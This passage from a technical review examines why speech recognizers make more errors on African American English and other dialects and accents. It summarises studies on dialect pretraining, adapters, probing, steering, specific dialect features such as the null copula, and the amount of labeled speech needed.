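An experiment at Meta on Spanish accents comes closer to measuring a gap. In *Pushing the performances of ASR models on English and Spanish accents*, Chitkara, Riviere and colleagues (2022) trained a wav2vec 2.0 network on about 3,000 labeled hours of Spanish, once without pretraining and once after pretraining on 25,000 hours of unlabeled speech in several European languages. On recordings from users, pretraining reduced errors for all five accents. WER fell from 29.4% to 25.0% for Argentinian Spanish, the accent with the lowest WER, and from 47.4% to 43.6% for the Spanish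 of Spain, the accent with the highest. The gap between the two grew slightly, from 18.0 points to 18.6. As a share of the Argentinian WER, it grew from 61% to 74%.

On volunteers' recordings from Common Voice, the gap between the best-served and worst-served accents narrowed instead, from 7.2 points to 4.4. But that test set had less than four hours of audio, with only 0.2 hours for the accent that had the highest WER before pretraining. The user recordings are better evidence because they include 19 to 24 hours per accent.

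### Pretraining on dialect speech

If audiobooks fall short because they contain little dialect, the obvious remedy is to pretrain on dialect audio. For AAE, the 160 hours of CORAAL are far too few to pretrain a large model from scratch, and no one seems to have published an experiment with a larger collection. Researchers have tried this approach with other languages.

Arabic is the most informative case. News, books and schools use Modern Standard Arabic, but people speak regional dialects in daily life. In *Dialectal Coverage And Generalization in Arabic Speech Recognition*, Djanibekov, Toyin and colleagues (2024) compared two versions of a speech model called ArTST. They pretrained the first almost entirely on Standard Arabic and added many dialects to the pretraining data for the second. They fine-tuned both versions on the same labeled data, starting with Standard Arabic and then, for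 the dialect tests, moving to the two or three hours of transcribed speech they had for each dialect.

| Test recordings | WER, standard pretraining | WER, dialects added | Absolute gap to Standard Arabic | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Arabic | 12.8% | 12.4% | – | – |
| Egyptian | 37.1% | 33.2% | 24.3 → 20.8 points | 190% → 168% |
| Moroccan | 49.4% | 48.9% | 36.6 → 36.5 points | 286% → 295% |

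The Standard Arabic recordings are news broadcasts and the dialect recordings are YouTube videos, so dialect accounts for only part of these gaps, and the change in each gap is more meaningful than its size. For Egyptian, both the absolute and the relative gap shrank. For Moroccan, hardly anything changed, and Djanibekov and colleagues point out that the pretraining data had much more Egyptian than Moroccan speech. The second version also had more audio in total, but if that were the whole explanation, Moroccan should have improved more.

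The same team tested both versions on a collection with ten dialects, before and after fine-tuning on labeled speech from each. Adding dialects to the pretraining lowered the average WER by 4.3 points before fine-tuning, from 54.7% to 50.4%, but by only 0.8 points after it, from 35.4% to 34.6%. These averages leave out Jordanian because the first version's score on it before fine-tuning is identical to its Saudi score and may be a copying error.

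A separate Saudi collection did not follow this pattern. Dialect pretraining lowered its WER from 39% to 30%, with or without fine-tuning on 418 labeled hours. The pretraining data also included recordings from that collection, so the model may have adapted to the recordings as well as to the dialect.

Results from Finland fit the main Arabic pattern. In *From 2.1M Hours of Raw Broadcast Audio to Finnish Speech SSL*, Getman, Lehtonen and colleagues (2026) pretrained wav2vec 2.0 models on 471,000 hours of varied radio, television and online audio. They compared these with earlier models of the same design and size, pretrained on 158,000 hours of audio, mainly from clean talk radio. On radio broadcasts unlike anything in the labeled data, the new models made 9.5% to 12.8% fewer errors. On colloquial Finnish, the largest new model had a WER of 16.3%, compared with 16.4% for the earlier model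 of the same size. The extra audio probably helped so little there because the labeled data already included a large amount of colloquial Finnish.

Getman and colleagues kept only the recordings that an existing recognizer transcribed with high confidence, about half of the total. This filter removes noise and foreign languages, but it could also remove dialect speakers whose speech the recognizer handles badly, a possibility the researchers did not test.

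Even pretraining on a great deal of dialect audio may leave an error gap. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging LLM and Self-Supervised Training Models for Speech Recognition in Chinese Dialects*, pretrained a model on about 300,000 hours of unlabeled dialect and accented speech, then trained it with a large language model on 40,000 labeled hours. Their largest system got 7% to 8% of characters wrong in Mandarin, 11% in Cantonese, 18% in Shanghainese and 23% in the speech of Hunan. They did not train a version without the dialect pretraining, which might have had a much larger gap.

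Models can also generate pseudo-labels for unlabeled dialect audio. *GigaSpeech 3* (2026) used self-supervised learning to build a separate transcription model for each of five Arabic dialects, then ran these models on unlabeled speech and filtered the transcripts to make a much larger training set.

### Thirty hours of untranscribed accents

Pretraining from scratch takes a lot of audio and computing power. Researchers can instead take a finished model and continue its pretraining on a small amount of audio from the speakers it recognizes poorly, which takes less computing power. Bhatia, Sinha and colleagues (2023) did this at Amazon in *Don't Stop Self-Supervision*, using HuBERT, which other researchers had pretrained on 60,000 hours of audiobooks.

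They froze HuBERT's weights and inserted a small network, called a residual adapter, after each of its 24 Transformer layers. If x is the vector that a layer outputs, the adapter replaces it with

x + W₂ · max(0, W₁ · norm(x))

Here norm rescales the vector, W₁ maps it to 1,024 numbers, the maximum sets any negative numbers to zero, and W₂ maps the result back to the original number of dimensions. Because the adapter adds its result to x, the original information stays available. Training adjusts only the adapters, which have 16% as many parameters as HuBERT, so a company can store a single copy of HuBERT plus a set of adapters for each accent.

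Bhatia and colleagues continued pretraining HuBERT on its original task, but with recordings from a single accent. They then trained a recognizer on the model's output using the 960 labeled hours of LibriSpeech. They used no transcripts of accented speech at any stage. For comparison, they also retrained all of HuBERT's weights on each accent.

| Accent | Untranscribed audio | Errors removed, adapters | Errors removed, all weights |
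|---|---|---|---|
| Indian | 31.4 hours | 23.9% | 27.2% |
| Scottish | 6.6 hours | 28.5% | 27.8% |
| German | 30.2 hours | 17.7% | 22.8% |
| Chinese | 29.3 hours | 20.8% | 22.7% |

With adapters, the WER fell from 24.8% to about 19% for Indian speakers and from 52.0% to about 37% for Scottish speakers. The average reduction of 22.7% is not far below the 29% that Aksënova's team got on a different test by adding 45 hours of transcribed accented speech to the fine-tuning data. Most Scottish people speak English as their first language, although Bhatia and colleagues call all four accents non-native, so the Scottish result is the most relevant to AAE. It also came from the least audio.

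Some of the improvement is probably unrelated to accent. The Indian and Scottish training and test recordings all came from Common Voice, and Bhatia and colleagues don't say whether any speakers appear in both sets. On two other collections of Indian speakers, the Indian adapters removed 12.6% and 6.7% of errors, compared with 23.9% on Common Voice. The researchers attribute the remaining improvement to accent, since the speakers were different. But the extra audio also exposed HuBERT to recordings from ordinary people's microphones after 60,000 hours of audiobooks. Continuing the pretraining on 30 hours of mainstream speakers from Common Voice would have shown how much that contributes.

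Adapters can narrow the gap because they leave the original weights unchanged. Mainstream speakers can keep using the unmodified model, which has a WER of 2.3% on the "clean" LibriSpeech test, so any reduction in WER for accented speakers narrows both the absolute and relative gap, as long as the software picks the right adapters for each speaker. This would no longer hold if the developer also made adapters for mainstream speakers and they benefited just as much. Instead of adapters, other researchers have given the model a separate set of learned vectors for each accent, called an accent-specific codebook.

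CORAAL has about five times as much audio as Bhatia's team used for any single accent, so someone could try this method on AAE. The test recordings would have to come from another corpus to avoid the problem Li's team had when they fine-tuned Whisper on CORAAL.

### Lopsided pretraining data

None of these experiments shows how large a share of the pretraining audio a group needs. Meng, Chou and colleagues (2021) varied that share in *Don't Speak Too Fast*, but by gender, not dialect. They built 100-hour sets from LibriSpeech, ranging from all female speakers to all male, and pretrained two small models on each set. They then froze the models and trained simple classifiers on their output for five tasks, including recognizing phonemes, the individual sounds of speech.

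Pretraining on only female or only male speech usually gave the worst results. In phoneme recognition with one of the models, accuracy for women dropped quickly as the share of male voices rose, and the reverse happened for men. But 10% to 20% female speech was enough to bring the results for women close to those for men.

There is no strong reason to expect the same threshold for dialect. Men and women who read audiobooks differ in pitch but mostly use the same sounds and grammar, whereas AAE and MAE differ in sounds and grammar. If the threshold were the same, a pretraining set the size of Libri-Light would need at least 6,000 hours of AAE, nearly 40 times what CORAAL contains.

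Meng and colleagues also compared pretraining on predictable and unpredictable sentences and found little difference. Doubling the playback speed of the pretraining audio raised the phoneme error rate from about 50% to 65%, and halving the speed raised it to between 54% and 57%. So unusual wording in the pretraining audio increased errors less than unusual sound did. But all the sentences came from books, so even the unpredictable ones would rarely have included AAE grammar.

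Balancing the pretraining data may not be enough to close the error gap. Herron and colleagues compared models pretrained on English audiobooks, on more varied English, on 53 languages and on French alone. All of them performed worse for non-native speakers of English than for native speakers, even the French model, whose pretraining data included no mainstream English. Herron and colleagues suggest that some groups' recordings may be inherently harder to model.

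### Social bias in a model's vectors

Researchers also use the word "bias" for something that involves no transcription errors at all. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *On the social bias of speech self-supervised models*, measured whether pretrained models place one group's voices closer to pleasant-sounding speech than another's. Each recording becomes a vector, w. The researchers compare it with vectors from a set A of recordings with positive emotion and a set B with negative emotion, using cosine similarity:

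s(w) = average of cos(w, a) over A − average of cos(w, b) over B

For two groups of speakers, X and Y, the effect size is

d = (average of s over X − average of s over Y) / standard deviation of s over both groups

If X is American speakers and Y is Korean speakers, a positive d means the American recordings are closer to the positive ones. By convention, an effect of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. For this pair, d was 0.68 for the basic version of HuBERT and 0.69 for the large version of wav2vec 2.0. It was between −0.12 and 0.13 for fixed-formula features like those in Chang's baseline, so the association came from pretraining.

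All these models learned from the same 960 hours of LibriSpeech, so Lin and colleagues could study the training process separately from the data. The effect size (d) tended to grow as pretraining went on. Model size had no consistent effect on it. The large wav2vec 2.0 had a higher d than the base model for nationality (0.69 against 0.21) but a lower one for gender (0.58 against 1.21). Each group had only 55 to 60 recordings, and Lin's team did not test AAE.

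The statistic d compares how close a model places AAE and MAE voices to cheerful speech, so the first of these results doesn't show that longer pretraining widens the gap in word error rates. A model with a d of zero could still confuse "past" with "pass" far more often for AAE speakers, and a model that associates AAE voices with anger could transcribe every word correctly. That association could still matter for software that judges a caller's mood. To find out whether the error gap grows during pretraining, researchers would have to save copies of a model at intervals, train the same recognizer on each copy and test them all on matched AAE and MAE recordings.

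## Which dialect features cause the errors and where in the model they arise

Pretraining on more varied audio lowers error rates on AAE but leaves many errors, and the usual way to remove the rest is to train on transcribed dialect speech. Transcription is expensive, so it helps to know which features of AAE cause the most errors, and whether a pretrained model loses the sounds of AAE in its early layers or retains them and then outputs the wrong words. A model that retains them may need only a little training of its final layers.

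### A missing consonant and a missing verb

In *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English*, Hamid Mojarad and Kevin Tang measured the effects of consonant cluster reduction, which turns "test" into "tes'", and the null copula, a missing "is" or "are", as when a young speaker in Washington, DC, said "They almost alike". Speakers of African American English leave out the verb only where mainstream American English allows a contraction, such as "They're almost alike", so they keep the "are" at the end of "that's what they are".

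Earlier studies found that both pronunciation and grammar cause errors. *Uneven success* (Wassink, Gansen and Bartholomew, 2022) attributed 20% of a Microsoft system's errors to dialect pronunciations, and consonant cluster reduction was the most frequent source of the AAE-related ones. *Understanding Racial Disparities in Automatic Speech Recognition* (Martin and Tang, 2020) found that Mozilla's DeepSpeech and Google Cloud Speech made more errors on habitual "be" and the words around it than on other uses of "be".

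Features can also occur together, as in "be comin'", which a recognizer may turn into "became", changing the tense. If one error removes context the recognizer needs for the next word, two features in the same utterance could cause more errors than the sum of their separate effects. Mojarad and Tang set out to test this.

### Four experiments on five systems

The researchers ran five recognizers, exactly as the developers had released them, on 10,036 CORAAL utterances from 223 speakers. An utterance is a stretch of speech between two pauses. Two of the recognizers were versions of Kaldi, an older design that has separate models for sounds and word sequences and no self-supervised pretraining. The others were two sizes of wav2vec 2.0 and the smallest English-only version of Whisper.

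One experiment covered 4,891 utterances that contained words ending in a consonant cluster, like "test", but had no place for "is" or "are". Another covered 2,706 utterances with a present or missing "is" or "are" but no cluster words. The last two used the same 2,439 utterances, which contained both. One measured each utterance's WER, and the other measured whether the system transcribed the cluster word correctly.

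The table gives the effect of each feature on its own. The odds ratio is the odds of recognizing a fully pronounced word correctly divided by the odds for a reduced one. If a system gets a full "test" right 80% of the time, the odds are 4 to 1. With an odds ratio of 2, the odds for "tes'" are 2 to 1, so the system gets it right 67% of the time.

| System | Labeled training data | Overall WER | Odds ratio, full vs. reduced word | Added WER with null copula |
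|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaldi, less data | 250 hours | 56.4% | 2.14 | 9.7 points |
| Kaldi, more data | 2,500 hours | 55.3% | 2.16 | 13.6 points |
| wav2vec 2.0 base | 960 hours | 47.9% | 1.93 | 11.1 points |
| wav2vec 2.0 large | 960 hours | 42.1% | 1.56 | 13.0 points |
| Whisper tiny | 680,000 hours | 28.5% | 1.23 | 11.7 points |

Both wav2vec 2.0 models had lower overall error rates than the larger Kaldi system with fewer than half as many labeled hours, even though their labeled speech came from audiobooks and Kaldi's included podcasts and YouTube. Mojarad and Tang had first tried a Kaldi system trained on LibriSpeech, the source of wav2vec 2.0's labels, but its output on AAE conversation was unusable. These results are consistent with pretraining replacing some labeled data for AAE speakers, although the wav2vec 2.0 and Kaldi designs differ in other ways too.

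Cluster reduction made every system more likely to misrecognize the reduced word but had little effect on the rest of the utterance. When Mojarad and Tang counted each utterance once, only wav2vec 2.0 large had a reliably higher WER on utterances with reduced clusters, by 2.4 to 2.9 points. The null copula raised WER by about 10 to 14 points in all five systems.

A single inserted "is" or "are" could explain most of that, since it adds 12.5 points to the WER of an eight-word utterance. Mojarad and Tang did not check what the systems wrote where the verb was missing, but they found that the odds of getting a cluster word right were 1.3 to 1.6 times lower when the utterance also had a null copula. This suggests that a missing verb also leads to errors in other words.

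Recording quality could also explain the effect. In the utterances with both features, most examples with "is" or "are" came from Washington interviews recorded between 2015 and 2017, while the null copulas came from across CORAAL, including interviews from the 1960s. The statistical models did not adjust for interview location or date, so older equipment may account for part of the effect. The recent Washington interviews contain both forms, so a comparison within them would largely avoid the problem.

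### Adding or compounding

Suppose a reduced cluster adds 2 points to the WER and a null copula adds 12. An utterance with both should have a WER 14 points higher if the effects add, and more than 14 points higher if they compound. In all five systems, the combined effect was 1 to 3 points smaller than the sum, a difference that chance could easily produce. The margins of error allow for a combined effect up to 8 points below the sum or 4 points above it.

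This test had little chance of detecting compounding because cluster reduction has so little effect on WER. The test on individual words is more informative because cluster reduction clearly has an effect there in four of the five systems. It also showed no compounding. Mojarad and Tang repeated both tests separately for null copulas before "-ing" verbs and for those elsewhere. Of the 30 tests in total, one indicated compounding, and chance alone would produce one or two.

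### Larger models make fewer errors, but the effects remain

The larger wav2vec 2.0 model had a WER 5.8 points lower than the base model's, but the null copula's effect was larger, at 13.0 points compared with 11.1. With ten times as much labeled data, Kaldi's WER fell by 1.1 points, while the null copula's effect grew from 9.7 points to 13.6. The effect of cluster reduction on the word itself shrank in wav2vec 2.0 and stayed the same in Kaldi. Mojarad and Tang did not test whether these differences between systems are statistically reliable, so the safest conclusion is that a larger model and more labeled data did not consistently reduce either effect.

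Whisper had by far the lowest WER, but the null copula raised its WER by about as much as it raised the others'. The increase was 11.7 points, or about 40% of Whisper's average WER, the largest share of any system. Reducing other kinds of errors therefore doesn't guarantee fewer errors from the null copula. This may be because AAE grammar is rare in the training data for models of any size. Mojarad and Tang cite an estimate that AAE makes up between 0.007% and 0.18% of the documents in open text collections used to train language models.

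### Did the speaker say the "t"?

CORAAL's transcripts use the standard spelling "test" whether or not the speaker pronounced the final "t". Mojarad and Tang therefore used a forced aligner, a program that matches a transcript to its recording. They gave it both pronunciations of each word, and it selected the one that fit the sound better.

To check these choices, two people listened to 2,714 of the words. The aligner agreed with one of them on 64% of the words (kappa 0.29) and with the other on 41% (kappa 0.06). The two people agreed with each other on only 60% (kappa 0.18). Kappa is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. It is often unclear whether a speaker said the "t", because people can pronounce it faintly.

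The study's main weakness is that the aligner can mislabel words. Random mislabeling makes the two groups of words look more alike than they are, so cluster reduction may do more harm than measured. But the mislabeling may not be random. On a noisy recording, the aligner may miss a "t" that the speaker said, and the noise also raises the WER, which would exaggerate the effect of cluster reduction.

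Labels for the null copula are much better, because CORAAL's transcribers wrote the verb only if the speaker said it. Mojarad and Tang labeled many examples by hand and trained a classifier to find others. The classifier made one mistake in 300 test cases, and they checked the examples it selected. The large difference between the two effects may be partly due to the quality of the labels.

In an earlier study, *Automatic Speech Recognition of African American English* (2025), Mojarad and Tang used the same kind of aligner without a human check. They ran wav2vec 2.0 large on 34 hours of Washington interviews from 1968 and 1969. Cluster reduction raised WER by 2.6 points, and saying "-in'" for "-ing" raised it by 4.0. They suspected that short forms are easier to confuse with other words. For example, "tes'" is one sound away from 21 words, including "guess" and "ten".

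Adding a language model reduced the number of wrong transcriptions of the studied words from 12,734 to 8,283, and the share of these errors that were such near neighbors from 7.9% to 3.3%. Even with it, cluster reduction raised WER by 3.1 points. The language model was trained on transcripts of the same interviews, so it would probably help less with new speakers.

### Looking for the missing consonant inside the model

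Probing means training a small classifier on the output of one layer of a frozen model to test whether that output contains a particular kind of information. Mojarad and Tang (2026), in *Layer-wise Probing of wav2vec 2.0 and Whisper for Consonant Cluster Reduction*, probed all 12 layers of the base version of wav2vec 2.0 and all 12 layers of Whisper-small's encoder, which processes the sound. They used 6,760 words from CORAAL, about half of which a forced aligner had labeled as reduced, and tested each classifier on speakers it had not been trained on.

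The classifiers distinguished reduced words from full ones with 70% to 80% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. In wav2vec 2.0, accuracy peaked at layer 5 and rose again near layer 9. In Whisper, it rose toward the middle layers and then leveled off.

In a second test, Mojarad and Tang checked whether the models retain the identity of a consonant that the speaker dropped. They took reduced words ending in "nt" or "nd" and trained classifiers to distinguish the two endings using only the vectors for the "n", then tested them on fully pronounced words. Accuracy peaked near layer 9, at about 93.5% for wav2vec 2.0 and 95% for Whisper. They conclude that the models represent reduction as a matter of degree, with reduced forms close to the full ones, and that the "n" carries traces of the missing "t" or "d".

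There are other possible explanations. The models processed the whole utterance, so the vectors for "n" also contain information about the surrounding words. The researchers used different speakers for training and testing and limited how often common words appeared, but the same words could occur in both sets. A classifier might therefore recognize "went" as a word without detecting any trace of the "t". Some of the supposedly reduced words may have had an audible "t" or "d", given how poorly aligners and people agree.

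In any of these cases, the middle layers contain enough information to separate "nt" words from "nd" words. This makes it less likely that errors on reduced words come from lost information, and more likely that some arise when later layers turn the vectors into text. Some of wav2vec 2.0's errors on these words may be phonetic spellings like the "dat" that Chang and colleagues counted, since Mojarad and Tang noticed that the model often writes "tes".

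### Scattered sounds

Other evidence suggests that the gap between groups begins much earlier in the model. Herron and colleagues trained a simple recognizer on each layer of eight models, including Whisper's encoder. In the self-supervised models, even the first layers, which were useless for recognition, were slightly worse for the groups of speakers that had the most errors later. The differences generally grew in later layers as recognition improved, and were close to their largest where the overall WER was lowest. Part of this growth is arithmetic, as it was when Chang and colleagues compared pretrained models with a much weaker baseline.

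Two problems could cause such a gap. A group's "t" sounds might cluster in a different place from other people's, so that a recognizer trained mostly on other people's speech would tend to misclassify them. Or they might be centered in the same place but more widely scattered, so that more of them overlap with other sounds. Training the final layer on the group's own speech would correct a shift but do little about scatter.

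Herron, Rossato and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and typifying demographic unfairness in phoneme-level embeddings*, tested both explanations on a collection of voice commands. They trained simple classifiers to identify individual sounds, using either one group's speech or the same amount of speech from a balanced mix of groups. Classifiers trained only on African American speakers were no better at identifying those speakers' sounds than classifiers trained on the mix. They also measured how far each example of a sound was from the three most similar examples by the same speaker. These distances were larger for African American speakers than for white speakers, and sounds with larger distances were harder to classify. They conclude that scatter probably matters more than shift.

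Only 98 people in the collection had an ethnicity label, and the labels don't show who speaks AAE. The researchers also used a forced aligner to find each sound, and they warn that it may be less accurate for some groups. Cluster reduction could be one reason. If someone says "test" in one command and "tes'" in another, an aligner set to find a "t" in both will label two different sounds as "t", and a regular feature of the dialect may then look like random scatter.

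### Why shifting the vectors does little

Models also retain information about the speaker's group. In *Speaker Group Encoding in Self-supervised Speech Recognition Models*, Herron, Rossato and colleagues (2026) found that after fine-tuning for speech recognition, age and gender became harder to detect in the later layers, while dialect and ethnicity remained about as detectable as before. Ethnicity was only weakly detectable, and in some models not at all. If a model's vectors indicate that a speaker belongs to a group with more errors, researchers might try to shift those vectors toward the vectors of a group with fewer errors.

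Bourrel, Issam and Spanakis (2026), in *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix*, tried this with Whisper, HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0, a technique known as steering. At a chosen layer, they averaged the vectors for each group and subtracted one average from the other to get a direction, v. They then replaced every vector h from the group with more errors with

h + α · v / ‖v‖

where α sets the size of the shift and ‖v‖ is the length of v. In some tests, they took the direction from a trained probe instead.

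One test shifted male speakers' vectors in wav2vec 2.0 toward female speakers'. The share of men's recordings that a probe on the next layer classified as female rose from 8.09% to 99.87%, but the men's word error rate (WER) also rose slightly, from 36.76% to 36.88%. The shift had almost disappeared by the last layer. In a similar test on Whisper, the shift lasted to the last layer, but WER fell by only 0.24 points.

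The best of 22 selected settings reduced HuBERT's WER for native Spanish speakers from 11.96% to 11.27%, closing less than a tenth of the gap to native English speakers. Even this small improvement may be overstated, because it came from only 36 recordings and Bourrel and colleagues chose the 22 settings after a wider search.

A probe shows that a layer contains information, but the model may not use it to choose words. Shifting a vector can also damage what it encodes about the words. Bourrel and colleagues added the same vector at every moment of a recording, whereas a dropped "t" affects only a few moments. If scatter is the main problem, a constant shift could not solve it, because it moves every vector by the same amount and leaves them just as far apart. Bourrel and colleagues did not test AAE, and their method requires knowing a speaker's group in advance, which would make it hard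 to use in a product.

### Which utterances to transcribe

Mojarad and Tang recommend prioritizing the null copula when collecting training and test data. The evidence that it raises WER is consistent across five quite different systems, and there is little sign that larger models solve this. Since the effects of the two features seem to be additive, developers don't need to search specifically for utterances that combine them.

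A feature's overall effect also depends on how common it is. In the 150 clips that Koenecke and colleagues had coded for dialect density, pronunciation features outnumbered grammatical ones by seven to one. Seven pronunciation features that each added 2 points to the WER would do as much harm as one null copula. Mojarad and Tang can't determine which features cause the most errors in total, because they used only utterances with at least one of the features they were studying. It would therefore be unwise to transcribe only utterances with null copulas, and ordinary conversation already contains many reduced clusters.

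Searching existing transcripts for null copulas is inexpensive, but it works only if the transcribers wrote what they heard. For new recordings, the choice of speakers matters because the null copula tends to be more common among people from lower social classes. Mojarad and Tang did not train any recognizers, so their advice is still untested. A test could fine-tune two copies of a model on equal amounts of AAE, one on speech rich in null copulas and the other on speech chosen at random, and compare them on new speakers.

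Transcribers also need clear instructions. *Quantification of stylistic differences in human- and ASR-produced transcripts* (Heuser, Kendall and colleagues, 2024) compared four human transcripts of the same 10 hours of CORAAL and found that the WER between them ranged from about 10% to 20%. Most of the differences that the researchers could classify involved fillers and false starts, followed by AAE grammar. The transcription company Rev, which produced two of the transcripts, tells its transcribers to "use English grammar conventions while maintaining the integrity of what was spoken". A transcriber could take that as a reason to add the "are" in "they are almost alike". A model trained on such transcripts would learn to insert the verb, and a test scored against them would count the insertion as correct.

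## How many hours of transcribed dialect speech are needed

No published study seems to plot AAE error rates against hours of labeled AAE, with and without pretraining. The closest is an NVIDIA experiment that gives three points on such a graph. Other experiments vary the hours but use second-language accents, songs or a single speaker. They can suggest how error rates change with more hours, but not what the AAE error rate would be at a given number of hours.

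### Training with and without 88.6 hours of CORAAL

Huang, Kuchaiev and colleagues (2020), in *Cross-Language Transfer Learning, Continuous Learning, and Domain Adaptation*, pretrained a recognizer on 3,300 hours of transcribed English from five public collections, which include audiobooks, newspaper articles read aloud and telephone calls. Although this pretraining was supervised, the practical question is still how many hours of dialect speech must be transcribed, because transcripts of mainstream English already exist in bulk and AAE transcripts don't.

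The recognizer, QuartzNet, is a convolutional network trained with CTC. It comes in two versions, with 18.9 million and 6.4 million parameters, both far smaller than the models Chang and colleagues tested. At the time, CORAAL covered Washington, rural North Carolina and upstate New York. Huang and colleagues trained on 88.6 hours of it and set aside the other 4.9 hours, from 11 speakers, for testing. The test speakers included men and women from every location, age group and social class. They also tested each network on two sets of Wall Street Journal articles read aloud.

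| Network and training data | WER, CORAAL | WER, read news (two test sets) |
|---|---|---|
| Larger, 3,300 mainstream hours only | 50.9% | 5.6% and 3.4% |
| Larger, CORAAL only | 60.2% | 81.0% and 77.3% |
| Larger, mainstream, then CORAAL | 25.1% | 25.8% and 20.8% |
| Larger, mainstream, then CORAAL plus news | 25.9% | 8.3% and 5.6% |
| Smaller, CORAAL only | 45.6% | 65.4% and 60.3% |
| Smaller, news, then CORAAL | 41.5% | 45.4% and 38.1% |

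The larger network had a word error rate of at least 50% on CORAAL when it was trained on only one kind of speech. Pretraining it on mainstream English and then fine-tuning it on CORAAL lowered the rate to 25.1%.

The drop from 60.2% to 25.1% overstates the benefit of pretraining, because the smaller network reached 45.6% with the same 88.6 hours and no pretraining. The larger network may have done worse without pretraining because large networks can memorize a small training set instead of learning from it, and because Huang and colleagues gave it only 100 passes through CORAAL, compared with 400 for the smaller one. The pretrained network made 45% fewer errors than the smaller network.

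Pretraining on less speech helped much less. When Huang and colleagues pretrained the smaller network on news readings alone and then fine-tuned it on CORAAL, it made only 9% fewer errors than without pretraining. The larger network was also pretrained on more varied data, so the experiment can't show whether its size or its data mattered more.

The figures allow a rough estimate of the hours saved. The pretrained network's WER was 50.9% with no CORAAL speech and 25.1% with 88.6 hours of it. The best network without pretraining reached 45.6% with all 88.6 hours. If the pretrained network's WER fell in a straight line, it would pass 45.6% after about 18 hours. Learning curves usually fall fastest at the start, so it probably got there sooner. By this estimate, pretraining replaced at least 70 of the 88.6 hours.

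This estimate compares networks of different sizes, and it holds only for a WER of 45.6%, which is too high for most uses. Nobody knows how many hours of AAE a network without pretraining would need to reach a WER of 25%, but it could be several times what CORAAL contains.

### Forgetting mainstream English

The gap between CORAAL and read news is a misleading measure of how much fine-tuning on CORAAL helped. Averaged over the two news sets, the gap fell from 46 percentage points to 2, but only about 26 points of that change came from better recognition of CORAAL. The other 19 came from worse recognition of news, where the WER rose from 3–6% to 21–26%.

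A recognizer trained on news recordings and then only on interviews can get worse at transcribing news, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. The same weights process both kinds of speech, so a change that reduces errors on interviews may increase errors on news. Training doesn't correct this because the loss no longer includes errors on news recordings.

Fine-tuning does less damage to accuracy on the old data if some of that data stays in the mix. When Huang and colleagues fine-tuned on CORAAL and news readings together, the WER on news stayed between 5.6% and 8.3%, and the WER on CORAAL was only 0.8 points higher than after fine-tuning on CORAAL alone. The average gap was then 19 points, which is less misleading than the 2-point gap. The network still made 50% more errors on one news set and 65% more on the other than before fine-tuning. Huang and colleagues also mixed in only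 one of the five pretraining collections and did not report results on the other four.

The interviews and the news readings differ in style, vocabulary and microphones as well as dialect, so none of these gaps is a dialect gap in the sense of Koenecke and colleagues. Interviews with mainstream speakers would have shown how much of the remaining 19 points is due to AAE.

### Singapore English

Huang and colleagues ran a similar experiment on Singapore English with about 20 times as much labeled speech, 1,856 hours from 987 people. Neither the 50 test speakers nor the sentences they read were in the training data. Everyone read aloud, as in LibriSpeech, so LibriSpeech is a better comparison for this data than news was for CORAAL.

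| Training data | WER, Singapore | WER, LibriSpeech "clean" | WER, LibriSpeech "other" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,300 mainstream hours only | 22.5% | 3.9% | 10.6% |
| Singapore only | 18.1% | 46.8% | 58.8% |
| Mainstream, then Singapore | 10.0% | 19.9% | 31.8% |
| Mainstream, then Singapore plus LibriSpeech | 9.5% | 4.2% | 11.5% |

Pretraining removed about 45% of the errors here too, even though one would expect it to help less with so much labeled speech. Part of the reason may be that Huang and colleagues limited fine-tuning to ten passes through the data. If they also gave the network that wasn't pretrained only ten passes, its error rate may still have been falling when training stopped.

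Mixing in LibriSpeech worked even better than mixing news into CORAAL. Recognition of Singapore English improved slightly, and recognition of LibriSpeech was almost as good as before. The absolute error gap between Singapore English and "clean" shrank from 18.6 points to 5.3, and the relative gap from 474% to 125%. Unlike the 2-point gap on CORAAL, this gap narrowed because the recognizer made fewer errors on Singaporean speech.

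Some of the forgetting after fine-tuning on CORAAL probably comes from the change of style and vocabulary rather than dialect, since a change of wording can cause forgetting even within one accent. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned the pretrained network on another 2,691 hours of Singaporeans reading aloud, this time sentences full of local names. The WER on such sentences fell from 54.1% to 6.0%, but on the ordinary sentences, read by people with the same accent, it rose from 22.5% to 72.9%. Fine-tuning on both kinds of sentence gave 6.7% on those with local names and 10.6% on the ordinary ones.

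### An hour of one man's recordings

San, Bartelds and colleagues (2022), in *Automated speech tools for helping communities process restricted-access corpora*, worked with tapes from the early 1970s in which Jimmie Barker, the last first-language speaker of Muruwari, explains that Australian language in English. They took a version of wav2vec 2.0 that other researchers had already fine-tuned on 300 hours of American telephone calls, and fine-tuned it further on varying amounts of Barker's transcribed English, starting with less than a minute.

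| Labeled speech | WER |
|---|---|
| None | 36.3% |
| 39 seconds | 19.1% |
| 3.25 minutes | 15.1% |
| 13 minutes | 13.2% |
| 39 minutes | 11.8% |
| 65 minutes | 10.1% |

Thirty-nine seconds of speech removed nearly half the errors. San and colleagues repeated the test with ten different samples and got similar results, with error rates averaging 18.2% and none above 19.5%.

All the training and test speech came from Barker, though. The model could have adapted to his voice, his tape recorder, his habitual phrases and the transcribers' conventions as well as to Australian English, and the experiment can't separate these effects. The result is encouraging for anyone with a large archive of one person's speech, but it is very weak evidence of how well 39 seconds from one AAE speaker would prepare a model for another.

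Technical choices can also matter more than the amount of speech. In an earlier attempt, San and colleagues let the software reassign the model's outputs to letters, so the output for "E" might now stand for "C". The model then had to relearn which output stood for which letter, and after 13 minutes of training speech it still got 98% of the words wrong. It needed 39 minutes to bring that down to 19%. Once they kept the original letters, 39 seconds of speech was enough to reach the same level. A disappointing result from a small dialect collection may therefore be due to the setup.

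San and colleagues also timed four annotators to see how much a recognizer's draft speeds up labeling. Transcribing the English in a half-hour recording took 91.5 minutes by hand and 63 minutes when the annotators corrected a draft from the original model, which had a WER of 36%. Drafts from fine-tuned models, with WERs of 19% and 14%, took 55.5 and 59.5 minutes to correct. The original model's drafts therefore cut transcription time by about a third, and the more accurate drafts cut it only a little further. The test covered only a handful of recordings, and the annotators already knew Barker's voice well.

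### Forty and 160 hours of testimony

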